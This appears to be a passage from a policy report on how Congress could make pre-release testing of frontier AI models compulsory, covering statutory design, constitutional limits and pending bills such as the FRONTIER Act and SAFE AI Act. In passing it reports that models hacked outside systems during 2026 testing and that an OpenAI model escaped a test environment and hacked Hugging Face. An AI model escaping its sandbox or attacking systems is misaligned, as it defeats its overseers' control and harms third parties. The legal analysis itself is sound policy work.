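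The statute would also have to define "release" narrowly enough that a developer could give its model to outside testers without breaking the law. The FRONTIER Act does this by excluding access that a developer gives a third party mainly to develop or evaluate the model.

### Access, tests and results

The statute would have to define "access", because otherwise a developer could open an ordinary customer account for CAISI and claim to have complied. It would have to require developers to provide the model versions with weaker safeguards that CAISI now often receives, or let the agency specify which versions it needs. Evaluators would also need records of the developer's own tests. If a developer withheld them, the agency would need the power to issue a subpoena that a court could enforce, as NIST's director can after a building collapse.

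Thirty days at the end of development may also be too late to change much. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would include embedded evaluators, whom Amodei had described in an earlier essay as outsiders with employee-like access. Anthropic has begun working with some such evaluators. They could see problems while a model is still in training, but requiring them would be much more intrusive than the sample rule.

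Congress should let the agency set the tests, since a test for hacking ability can become too easy within months. Ordinary rulemaking is slow for updating such tests. Mark and Scher calculated that the White House budget office can take up to 90 days to review a proposed rule, public comment usually takes another 30 to 60, and a second White House review can take up to 90 more. Those steps could take eight months, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer the comments. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI regulator from the White House reviews, and note that Congress could also waive public comment.

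A less drastic solution is to require ordinary rulemaking for the subjects of testing and the developer's rights, but let the agency update individual tests by a shorter procedure. It could keep the questions secret, which it would have to do anyway to stop developers from training models on them. Courts would still ask whether the agency had evidence for its tests and applied them consistently, so it would need to record why it chose each one.

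The statute also has to say what happens after a bad result. The agency could tell the developer privately, publish the finding, order a repair, delay the release or forbid it. The sample rule provides only for private notice, so a developer could learn on day 29 that its model helps people make a biological weapon and lawfully release it on day 31.

In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology commented on a proposed framework that would require a CAISI test before a model's release. The framework did not let CAISI block a model, and a developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would bind companies only in proportion to CAISI's capacity, since an office that was too small would miss its deadlines.

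Drug law once had a similar default. Under the 1938 act, an application took effect after 60 days unless the government objected. In 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress required companies to wait for approval. After that, understaffing at the agency delayed drugs instead of letting them reach patients unexamined. AI companies would resist a similar change for AI. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, has said that reviews should take "a few days or a few weeks", according to Carvao in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*.

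Any statute that let the government delay or forbid a release would also need to set a standard for doing so. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained in July 2026 that officials had held back and then cleared models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but that "no one knows what made them too dangerous to release", or what would make them safe enough. Cato opposes vetting altogether, but people who support it can cite the same complaint as a reason to put a standard in the statute.

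### Penalties, secrets and money

The penalty has to be larger than the profit from ignoring the law, and the Defense Production Act's maximum fine of $10,000 is too small for that. A daily fine would grow with the length of the violation, and a fine set as a share of revenue would grow with the size of the company. The statute must also say whether the agency can impose the fine itself or has to ask a court, which is partly a constitutional matter.

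Fines work poorly if the harm is irreversible. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can copy them and no later order will get them all back. The government would therefore need the power to seek a court order quickly, before release. Developers would need quick review too, because if the agency wrongly classed a model as covered, a ruling a year later would be little use to a company that had already lost its customers to rivals. The June 2026 export order against Anthropic ended before any judge ruled on it.

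A statute would have to set rules for how regulators may use confidential test results. NIST's current law avoids this question by forbidding regulators to use what companies disclose when they help with the cybersecurity framework. A testing mandate could not copy that protection, because regulators would need to use the results against developers that broke the law. The Atomic Energy Act is a better model because it lets the commission use licensees' data only for national security and to protect public health and safety. An AI statute could also let the agency share a model's weaknesses with government security teams but not with competitors or the public.

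Congress would also have to fund mandatory evaluation. Sexton (2026), of the center-left think tank Third Way, argues in *Check Before Launch* that CAISI's present budget is too small to assess models systematically, and wants at least $100 million a year. Authorizing this sum in a statute would not provide it, because Congress appropriates money separately. The FDA relies partly on fees from drug companies, and an AI law could charge developers in the same way. But an agency that depends on fees from a handful of companies might hesitate to upset them.

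### Four strengths of mandate

"Mandatory evaluation" could describe at least four kinds of law, and they do not all need the same powers.

| Mandate | What the developer must do | Powers the agency needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Test its own model and report the results | Set the minimum content of reports, inspect records, punish false or missing reports |
| Government testing | Give the testers the model and wait | Obtain the model, set the waiting period, choose the tests, punish refusal |
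| Licensed audit | Hire an approved private auditor and open its records to it | License auditors and revoke licenses, set audit standards, ban conflicts of interest |
| Approval before release | Prove that the model meets a standard and wait for a decision | Set the standard, refuse or withdraw approval, hold hearings, stop an unapproved release |

Reporting is the cheapest of the four for the government, but a company can comply without disclosing much. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) gives the example of xAI, which meets California's transparency law with a document that describes its safety practices only in cursory, general terms. Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, argues that a federal agency could prevent this if Congress let it set a minimum quality for the documents. The agency would also need the power to inspect the test records, or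 it would have to take each company's word for the results.

Government testing, as in the sample rule, addresses that problem because the evaluators examine the model themselves. It needs far more people and computing power than reporting does, but it does not need an official definition of a safe model, so it could start while scientists were still debating one.

Licensed audits would move much of the work, and the cost, to private firms. Under a June 2026 House draft, according to Cybersecurity Dive, the auditors would get access to company materials and report their audits to CAISI. But the developer pays the auditor, and Bullock predicts that without strong rules auditors will compete to be the least trouble to their customers. He thinks an Illinois audit law is vulnerable to this problem because it gives no agency explicit power to make rules. The FRONTIER Act tries to counter the incentive.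 An auditor could lose its license if models it verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

Sexton suggests that private audits, unlike government tests, could also insulate decisions from White House politics, though he adds that outside auditors would find it harder than a government office to use classified information. A more basic flaw, according to Bullock, is that the draft House bill would let CAISI penalize a developer for not hiring an auditor but might not require the developer to act on the auditor's findings. He wants Congress to add a "clear statutory enforcement hook" because courts have become skeptical of agencies that derive such powers from general rulemaking clauses.

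Approval before release is the strongest mandate and the only one that needs a legal definition of "safe enough". Sexton favors it and criticizes the two House texts because neither requires anyone to decide, before a model is released, whether to block it. Under the FRONTIER Act, he notes, an auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could then suspend the model. That power would not require anyone to look for such risks before every release.

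Sexton also concedes the main objection to approval, that a president could use it to favor some companies and punish others for reasons unrelated to safety. A published standard and a right of appeal would reduce this risk but probably not remove it, because officials could still delay one company's application while hurrying another's. The three weaker mandates are less open to this abuse because none requires an official's consent for an ordinary release.

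Their order from weak to strong is only approximate. For example, an audit law that required developers to fix what auditors found would constrain them more than the sample rule, which lets them ignore every finding.

### One body or two

Congress would also have to decide whether CAISI should enforce the mandate. The argument against giving it that role is that developers might share less. They now give CAISI models with reduced safeguards and discuss the weaknesses that testers find, and they have less to fear from doing so because CAISI cannot fine them. If the same evaluators could start a penalty case, company lawyers would have good reason to limit what engineers told CAISI.

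There are precedents for separating investigation from regulation. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes and recommends changes, while the Federal Aviation Administration writes the rules. NIST's own building investigators can subpoena evidence but cannot impose a building code. Britain's AI Security Institute has no regulatory powers, but Transformer reports that it contributes to the work of British regulators and appears to have more influence across its government than CAISI has in Washington.

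There is also a strong case for combining the roles. Few people can evaluate a frontier model well, and two agencies would compete for them. A regulator without its own evaluators might also misunderstand or disregard test results. That seems to have happened in June 2026, when CAISI's tests apparently had little influence on the export order against Anthropic. Sexton adds that the FDA and other regulators already judge evidence and act on it.

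The argument from trust is weaker once testing is compulsory. Drug companies give the FDA detailed trial results, even though it can reject their products, because they cannot sell the drugs otherwise. A statute could require AI companies to provide a model, its test results and a month of access, but it would do less to secure information that Congress cannot list in advance, such as an engineer's remark that a model behaved oddly last week. Nobody has measured how much of CAISI's information is of that sort, so the size of the loss is unknown.

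A statute that separates the evaluators from the regulator would also have to specify what the evaluators report. If they reported everything, developers would be as guarded as they would be with a single agency, but if they reported nothing, the regulator would have to repeat the tests. A reasonable compromise is to keep one team of evaluators, put decisions about penalties in a separate office, and list in the statute the findings that the evaluators must report to that office, such as a model's serious ability to help build weapons.

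Whichever arrangement Congress chose, the regulator probably should not sit inside NIST. Companies tell NIST about their weaknesses for its other voluntary work, including the cybersecurity framework, and might tell it less if it could fine them over AI. The draft bill that Bullock reviewed would move CAISI out of NIST and make it a regulator elsewhere in the Commerce Department. Transformer reported that some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Energy, War or State Department instead, because Commerce's main mission, economic growth, could conflict with safety. The Energy Department already has national security expertise and an agreement with AI companies on supercomputing.

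A June 2026 bill from the House Science Committee (2026) addresses CAISI's place and powers only through an optional study. The Commerce Secretary "may conduct" one on moving CAISI to another Commerce agency or making it an agency of its own, with recommendations on any additional authority.

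## What would the Constitution still restrict after Congress acted?

If Congress enacted the sample rule, with its 30-day wait and its fine, the Commerce Department would have explicit statutory authority, and most of the arguments about NIST's old laws and the major questions doctrine would no longer apply. A developer could still argue that the new statute was unconstitutional. Arguments about delegation, jury trials, searches and trade secrets would probably change how Congress drafted a mandate without defeating it. Free speech is a more serious threat, mainly to a law that let officials refuse a release and much less to one that only made developers wait.

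### How much Congress can leave to an agency

The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and under the nondelegation doctrine Congress may not pass that power on. It may let an agency fill in details if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide it, a test that dates from 1928. The test is lenient. According to a Harvard Law Review comment on the latest case, *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935. One of those statutes let the president govern whole industries with little guidance beyond general aims such as expanding the economy.

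The latest case, the Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), concerned payments that Congress requires telephone companies to make into a fund that subsidizes communications services for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The FCC sets the rate every quarter, and for early 2022 it was 25.2 percent of the companies' projected revenue. Consumers' Research, a nonprofit, objected that the statute set no cap, so the FCC could in effect tax at will. Six justices upheld the scheme. Justice Kagan wrote that Congress had identified the people the fund was meant to help and had limited the subsidies to services that are essential, affordable and widely used.

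A testing statute could meet this standard in a few sentences. It would have to state what the tests are for, such as finding out whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, and set limits, such as the 30-day wait. Congress must give clearer guidance when an agency's decisions will "affect the entire national economy". A license for every advanced model might have that effect, but a month's testing of a few companies' products would not. Even a law that told officials to approve models in the public interest might survive, because the Court has upheld that phrase in other regulators' statutes by reading it in light of the rest of each statute. But it would invite a lawsuit that a more specific law would avoid.

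Kagan's opinion also helps with two problems an AI law would have, keeping its definitions current and funding the testing. Congress had described the subsidized services as "an evolving level", which the FCC redefines as technology advances, and the challengers argued that this let the agency rewrite its own powers. Kagan answered that the criteria stayed the same while the technology changed. Congress could likewise let the Commerce Department update the definition of a frontier model, if the statute listed what the department must consider. And since the Court refused to require a numerical cap on charges, Congress could probably fund CAISI through fees set to match the cost of testing.

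Notice & Comment suggests that the Court left the old test alone because the major questions doctrine and the end of Chevron deference already address its worries about broad delegations. Justice Kavanaugh, who joined Kagan's opinion, added that delegations to independent agencies, whose heads the president cannot freely dismiss, raise substantial constitutional questions of their own. Congress would therefore risk less by giving a testing power to the Commerce Secretary than by creating an independent AI commission.

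### Outside auditors

The Constitution is stricter about giving government power to private bodies, which matters for any law that relies on licensed auditors. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a replacement law that had boards of coal companies propose minimum prices, which a government agency then approved, rejected or changed.

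The telephone fund has a private administrator too, a nonprofit corporation owned by an association of carriers. It estimates the fund's expenses each quarter, and the FCC uses the estimates to set the rate. The challengers argued that the FCC rubber-stamped them. Kagan replied that how often an agency approves recommendations does not matter, as long as they cannot take effect without its agreement.

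An auditor that examined a model and reported to the Commerce Department would raise no constitutional problem. A statute that banned any release until a private auditor had certified the model would be riskier, because the auditor could block a release without any official reviewing the decision. Congress could fix this by letting developers appeal a refusal to the department for a fresh review, as the FCC provides when someone objects to a decision by the administrator of the Universal Service Fund. If the statute relied on standards written by an industry group, the department should also have to adopt each new version itself.

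### Fines and juries

The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in "Suits at common law", the kind of case that English courts of law heard when the United States was founded. The Supreme Court applied this right to a penalty imposed by a federal agency in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Jarkesy* (2024). The commission had accused an investment adviser, George Jarkesy, and his firm of fraud, tried the case in its own proceedings without a jury, and imposed a penalty of $300,000. Six justices held that Jarkesy was entitled to a jury because the penalty was meant to punish and the charge closely resembled the common-law claim of fraud.

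Chief Justice Roberts distinguished a 1977 case, *Atlas Roofing*, in which the Court had let an agency impose fines under workplace safety rules, because nobody could have brought a common-law suit over a violation of those rules. They resembled a building code. For example, they allowed a trench wall in solid rock to stand at 90 degrees but required one in loose, rounded sand to slope at 26 degrees.

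Releasing a model without the 30-day wait looks much more like breaking the trench rule in *Atlas Roofing* than like committing fraud, so the Commerce Department might be able to impose a fine for it without a jury. But Roberts declined to say whether *Atlas Roofing* is still good law, so it would be risky for Congress to rely on that case alone. A fine for lying to CAISI's testers would be harder to impose without a jury, because common-law fraud consists of lying about important facts.

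*FCC v. AT&T, Inc.* (2026) gives Congress a safer model. The FCC found that AT&T and Verizon had failed to protect their customers' location data, and it ordered penalties of about $57 million and $47 million. Both companies paid, then argued that they should have had a jury. On 4 June, eight Supreme Court justices upheld the FCC's procedure because the orders had not obliged the companies to pay. The FCC cannot seize a company's assets, charge interest or use an unpaid order against it. To collect, the Justice Department must win a new jury trial, in which the FCC's findings carry no weight.

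The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) suggests that Congress could copy this design in other laws, or let an accused company choose between the agency's hearing and a court. Under the FCC's design, however, a developer could ignore the order and wait up to five years for a lawsuit that the Justice Department need not bring. Congress could reduce the delay by letting the agency file its own suits, an option the report also raises. Stopping a release is easier, because injunctions historically came from courts that sat without juries.

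### Demanding the model

The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. In 1975 a federal safety inspector asked to look around the working areas of Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing company in Pocatello, Idaho. He had no warrant and no complaint against the company, which had come up in his agency's selection process. Bill Barlow refused to let him in. The workplace safety law authorized the visit, but in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) the Supreme Court held that the inspector needed a warrant if the owner objected. The agency could get one without suspecting a violation, by showing a judge that it had picked the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria.

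In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), five justices struck down a city rule that required hotels to show their mandatory guest registers to any police officer who asked. The rule was invalid because a hotelkeeper who refused could face arrest on the spot, six months in jail and a $1,000 fine without first having a chance to object to a neutral decision-maker. The city could still demand a register by subpoena, and officers who feared tampering could guard it until any objection was settled.

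Warrantless inspection is still allowed in closely regulated industries. The *Patel* majority said the Court had recognized only four: selling alcohol, dealing in guns, mining and running an automobile junkyard. AI development lacks the long history of detailed regulation that most of them share. But in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a mining case, the Court noted that an emerging and dangerous industry such as nuclear power should not be exempt from warrantless inspection just because its regulation is recent. If Congress passed a detailed licensing law for AI, the government could eventually make the same argument. A first testing law with one 30-day duty probably would not be enough to support it.

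The government has a good reply to a claim that the sample statute authorizes unreasonable searches, because officials would not be entering a developer's premises by force. A developer would submit its model as drug companies submit their trial results, and it could avoid the duty by not releasing the model. A careful Congress would still draft the statute to satisfy *Patel*. If the developer that plans a 15 March release believes its model is not covered, the statute should let it ask a judge to decide before any fine begins to run, and forbid it to alter or delete the model in the meantime.

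Embedded evaluators, whom Amodei wants inside the companies, are closer to the inspector in Barlow's. They would work on the premises, see engineers' messages and stay for months. Congress would have to provide for warrants when a company objected, or require companies to agree to admit them as a condition of a license. A judge would probably examine that condition more critically if it let evaluators read material unrelated to the model's dangers.

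### Trade secrets and model weights

A developer's most valuable property may be a file of model weights, and the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. The leading case on trade secrets is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). To sell pesticides, Monsanto had to register them with the EPA and submit health and safety data, which it had spent more than $23 million producing. Monsanto sued because the law let the EPA consider one company's data when evaluating a competitor's product and publish some of the data.

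The justices agreed that trade secrets are property. Whether the EPA had taken Monsanto's depended on what the law promised when the company submitted them. From 1972 to 1978 the law promised to protect data that a company marked as trade secrets, so the government would owe compensation if it used or disclosed the data in breach of that promise. After 1978 the law allowed the uses that Monsanto objected to. A company that submitted data in exchange for permission to sell a pesticide could no longer reasonably expect the EPA to avoid those uses, so they were not a taking.

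A testing mandate would be easier to defend against a takings claim if the statute stated in advance what CAISI would do with a model, because developers would know the terms when they submitted one. The company would also keep its weights and its right to sell. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court held that California had taken farmers' property by making them admit union organizers for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. But Chief Justice Roberts added that ordinary health and safety inspections will generally not count as takings.

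The developer's best answer is *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). The government wanted raisin growers to hand over part of their crop in some years to keep prices up, and it cited *Monsanto* to argue that this was a fair condition of selling the rest. Roberts rejected the comparison because raisins are "a healthy snack", not dangerous pesticides, and he denied that selling produce across state lines is a special benefit the government can withhold. A developer would say that selling software isn't one either. The government would say that a model able to break into hospital computers is more like a pesticide, and its best evidence would be CAISI's test results.

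Publishing a developer's trade secrets is legally riskier for the government than testing its model. Massachusetts passed a law in 1996 that made tobacco companies report the ingredients of each brand and let the state publish them. The First Circuit ruled in 2002 that this was a taking, even though the companies knew the terms. A statute could reduce the risk by letting CAISI publish its conclusions about a model but not the weights, the training methods or the developer's own test data.

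A developer could also plausibly demand payment if the National Security Agency received its model for a hacking test and then kept it for the agency's own operations. Congress could forbid such uses, require CAISI to delete its copy after the tests, or have evaluators work on the developer's own servers so that the weights never leave. A takings claim usually ends in compensation rather than a court order against the program, so trade secret claims would be more likely to make a badly written mandate expensive than to defeat it.

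### Are code, weights and outputs speech?

The Supreme Court has not decided whether the First Amendment protects software or the text that a model produces. Mark and Scher think it likely protects the algorithms that engineers write to train and run a model, because people read, discuss and improve them. Their main precedent is *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, in which Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program that the government treated as a weapon under its export rules. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit held that the licensing rules unlawfully restrained his speech. The ruling is not binding, because the court withdrew it to rehear the case and the government then loosened its rules.

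The panel protected source code but did not extend its ruling to object code, the version that computers run. Mark and Scher argue that weights resemble object code because they instruct a machine and engineers do not discuss the numbers one by one. The opposing argument is that a language model's function is to produce language, so nobody can separate what the weights do from what they express. Weights have no equivalent of the separate structural and decorative parts in a skyscraper's blueprint.

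The First Amendment case for protecting outputs is stronger. A person who uses a model to write a pamphlet is speaking through a tool. The First Amendment also protects people's right to receive information, even from foreign propagandists. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect outputs as their users' speech but not to treat the model itself as a speaker. But in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, ruling on a lawsuit over a boy's suicide, was not prepared at that stage to hold that a Character.AI chatbot's replies were speech.

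Even if software is speech, the government may regulate what the software does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs was partly expressive but upheld an order against posting it because the law targeted the program's function. Mark and Scher list several such rulings, including one on computer code for making untraceable guns. They still advise lawmakers to assume a high level of protection, which is prudent because the courts have settled little.

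### Waiting for testers and waiting for permission

A law that requires official permission before someone speaks is a prior restraint, the kind of limit on speech that judges distrust most. The law in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which required theaters to submit films to a state board before showing them, closely resembles the sample rule. Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without submitting it, and the state convicted him even though it conceded that the board would have approved the film. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because an exhibitor whose film the board rejected had to go to court himself and might wait a long time for an answer.

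Mark and Scher identify four safeguards that a licensing law needs under *Freedman* and later cases: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. A content-neutral law that regulates only the time, place or manner of speech does not need them.

The 30-day wait has a good chance of surviving under these rules. CAISI could not reject a model, so no official would have discretion to abuse, and the delay would end on a fixed date. The government could describe the wait as a content-neutral rule, which courts uphold if it serves an important interest and leaves other ways to communicate. A developer would answer that CAISI tests for answers about particular subjects, such as viruses, and that a month's delay is long for speech about current events. That objection would have more force if the developer were publishing weights for anyone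 to download, since publication is then the purpose of the release, but the law would still only delay it.

Requiring approval before release is much more open to a First Amendment challenge. A drug-style law makes the company prove that its product is safe, while the *Freedman* safeguards put the burden of proof on the government. Mark and Scher support approval and expect courts to accept it as long as the procedure is fair, but they also want developers to make the case for safety. If a court treated a model as speech, that burden might have to shift to the government. Congress could require the developer to supply the evidence, then give officials a short deadline to go to court and prove the danger.

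An official who refused a model because it would explain how to make a pathogen would also be judging content. The government would have to pass strict scrutiny by showing that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. It rarely succeeds, but it did in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Supreme Court let Congress ban even training in peaceful dispute resolution for designated terrorist groups, without proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher think the danger of AI-assisted biological weapons fits that precedent well, but that some judges may find the danger of people losing control of AI too abstract. Writing in 2025, they saw no demonstrated AI destruction to cite. The government could now point to the models that hacked outside systems during testing in 2026.

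Critics also argue that a safety test could alter lawful speech that no official meant to affect, and better drafting may not remove this objection. Developers would train their models to pass the official tests, and training a model against one kind of answer can change its answers on other subjects. The argument is strongest against broad standards such as "trustworthy" or "unbiased", and weakest against tests for a short list of abilities that help people commit serious crimes.

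Congress would be wise not to restrict the publication of research papers. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, Justice Potter Stewart would have allowed a ban on publication only if publishing would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. A testing law that also stopped researchers from publishing their methods would have to meet something like that standard.

### Forced reports

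The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer who advertised "no legal fees" for losing clients to add that they might still owe court costs. The Court reviewed the rule leniently because it covered factual and uncontroversial information about the lawyer's own services. Requiring developers to give CAISI the results of tests they have already run resembles Ohio's rule, and drug and securities laws routinely require companies to give facts to regulators.

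The Ninth Circuit was much less lenient in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California had required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The court held that this requirement was probably unconstitutional because it made companies state opinions on contested political subjects. An AI law would face the same problem if it made developers publish their views on whether their models spread misinformation. It would be easier to defend if it required them to report to CAISI how many times a model had completed a hacking test.

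## Which bills in Congress would create that power?

CAISI would gain compulsory powers under two House drafts, the Great American AI Act of June 2026 and the SAFE AI Act, which its sponsors outlined in November. Most of the bills that would compel AI developers to act instead give that power to the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security or a new official in the Commerce Department. Writing CAISI into a statute would not by itself make it a regulator. The bills that mainly do this keep testing voluntary, and the one from the House Science Committee expressly denies CAISI any power to regulate. Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December.

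### Codifying CAISI and keeping tests voluntary

The Senate bill is the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, from Senator Todd Young, a Republican from Indiana. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, is a cosponsor. The bill would put the office into law and direct it to develop voluntary testing standards, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The Commerce Secretary would appoint a director to oversee evaluations of AI systems made in the United States and by its competitors, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Those duties fall on the director, so a developer could still refuse to supply a model.

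The House bill, California Republican Jay Obernolte's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would have NIST establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation. The center's director would sign "voluntary agreements" with developers and evaluate their systems. The bill "does not confer upon the Director any regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority". It also rules out new enforcement authority for the Commerce Secretary and new regulatory authority for any agency.

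These disclaimers apply only to what the bill adds, so the Commerce Department would keep its powers under other laws. But the department would find it even harder to base the sample rule on NIST's old general clauses after Congress described CAISI's testing as voluntary.

The House bill could also make CAISI's work less useful to regulators. It would bar federal, state, local and tribal governments from regulating a developer's related activities with information the developer gave the center. NIST's cybersecurity work already has a similar protection, but its AI work does not. Export officials might then be unable to use what a company told CAISI to justify a letter like the one Anthropic received in June. They could argue that CAISI's own test results are not information the developer provided, but the bill is unclear on that point.

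CAISI would have a more secure place in government. The secretary would have to establish the center within 60 days and appoint a director within three months. The director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. But the director "may" publish evaluations and would not have to, so an administration could halt publication again, as officials reportedly did in June 2026. The center would also expire after five years unless Congress renewed it.

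The bill authorizes $20 million a year, twice what Congress gives CAISI now, and lets the center hire up to 15 experts on special pay terms. Obernolte called the sum insufficient and offered amendments to raise it to $100 million and remove the hiring cap, but withdrew both, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favored more money but wanted to settle the figure later. The committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June, with the study of whether CAISI needs more authority still optional.

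### Licensed auditors in the Great American AI Act

That June, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a much broader discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Its section codifying CAISI borrows text from Young's bill, according to DLA Piper. That section directs CAISI to assess AI systems using "publicly available or voluntarily provided information". The duties on developers are in two other sections, on transparency and audits. If Congress passed the codifying section without the other two, CAISI would have a long list of tasks but no power over developers.

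The transparency section covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had over $50 million in revenue the year before. They would have to publish a report on each new model by the day they release it, and tell CAISI within 15 days about critical safety incidents, such as the theft of model weights. Those with revenue above $500 million would also have to publish a safety framework and follow it. Some states already impose similar duties, including California through its transparency law.

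The audit would be the new federal duty. Each developer above the $500 million line would have to hire an auditor licensed by CAISI and give it timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. At least every six months, the auditor would check whether the company was following its own framework. It would also judge whether the safeguards were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The draft defines that risk as a foreseeable and material chance of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in specified ways such as a cyberattack.

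CAISI could write rules for auditors, revoke their licenses, order extra audits and read the full reports, but it could not order a developer to submit a model to CAISI's own testers. The developer that plans a 15 March release could still release its model that day, as long as it published its report and kept up with its audits.

As Bullock warned, a developer would not have to follow an auditor's recommendations. After each audit, it would have to describe the actions it had taken, "if any". The draft sets no fine for rejecting a recommendation, but it sets fines of up to $1 million per violation per day for failing to hire an auditor, refusing the auditor access, failing to report or keep records, or misleading CAISI in the report.

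Two passages complicate that reading. CAISI's rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". Only auditors hold licenses, so the phrase probably concerns discipline for auditors, but CAISI could argue that it reaches developers too. The Commerce Secretary could also issue rules setting thresholds and methods for managing catastrophic risk. If an auditor recommended something that such a rule already required, a developer that refused to follow the recommendation could be fined for breaking the rule.

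The draft would therefore let CAISI regulate auditors and the department above it regulate developers. But enforcement would have gaps. Violating the duty to show CAISI an unredacted audit carries no fine, so the Attorney General would have to seek a court order to enforce it. Auditors would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they had committed willful misconduct, which removes one reason to be strict with a paying client. The draft also repeats the ban on using information a company gave CAISI to regulate that company. A developer could cite that ban to keep its own audit reports out of a penalty case, although the drafters presumably did not intend this.

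The draft would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI for three years, plus fees from auditors and large developers. It would also bar states from specifically regulating the development of AI models. Both that ban and the federal duties would end after three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

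### Compulsion through other agencies

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's AI Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 is the bill closest to the sample rule. It would create a compulsory evaluation program in the Energy Department, and developers in the program would have to hand over materials on request, including code and model weights. A developer that did not take part could not lawfully deploy its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Developers would have to cooperate with the evaluation but would not have to pass it, so the developer in the running example would lose its 15 March date only if it refused to cooperate.

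The senators also wanted the program to inform a later law. The text on congress.wiki gives the Energy Secretary 360 days to recommend a permanent framework to Congress. The program would also assess whether AI systems could escape human control and propose options for government oversight, including nationalization.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful models to have a way to shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown or other limits in emergencies such as a loss of control. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, soon after an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) gives the maximum fines as $2 million a day for lacking the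 switch and $20 million a day for defying an order. The second figure is twice what the developer in the earlier illustration expected to earn each day, so at the maximum fine that developer would lose money by defying an order. The federal cybersecurity agency, not CAISI, would decide which companies and models the law covers.

Obernolte and Trahan reworked the safety provisions of their June draft into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists two more sponsors from each party and shows that the bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on 23 July. In this version, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, rather than CAISI's director, would license auditors and write the rules.

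The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives bases developers' duties on their size. Anyone who trains a model above the computing threshold would have to publish a report when releasing it and disclose critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor each year to check its compliance with that framework. Only a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would have to hire a licensed organization to judge whether the framework is adequate. A laboratory that had spent $20 billion but earned $4 billion would be exempt from that assessment. The duty would also begin only a year or more after the under secretary had licensed an organization able to do the work.

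One FRONTIER Act clause resembles the conditional bans in drug and nuclear law. A large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement. But the statement lists only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the fine for not having one is $10,000 a day.

The stronger power would be the Commerce Secretary's authority to suspend a model in an emergency. The bill would also override state laws that impose new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to BillTrack50's summary.

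### The proposals of November and December

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) compares three newer proposals. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with some power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. One is Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte does not formally sponsor. It still relies on independent organizations for testing and sets no binding federal safety standards.

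The SAFE AI Act would go furthest in making CAISI a regulator. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) proposed civil penalties, incident reporting and emergency authority to stop dangerous models. In the discussion draft that followed, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

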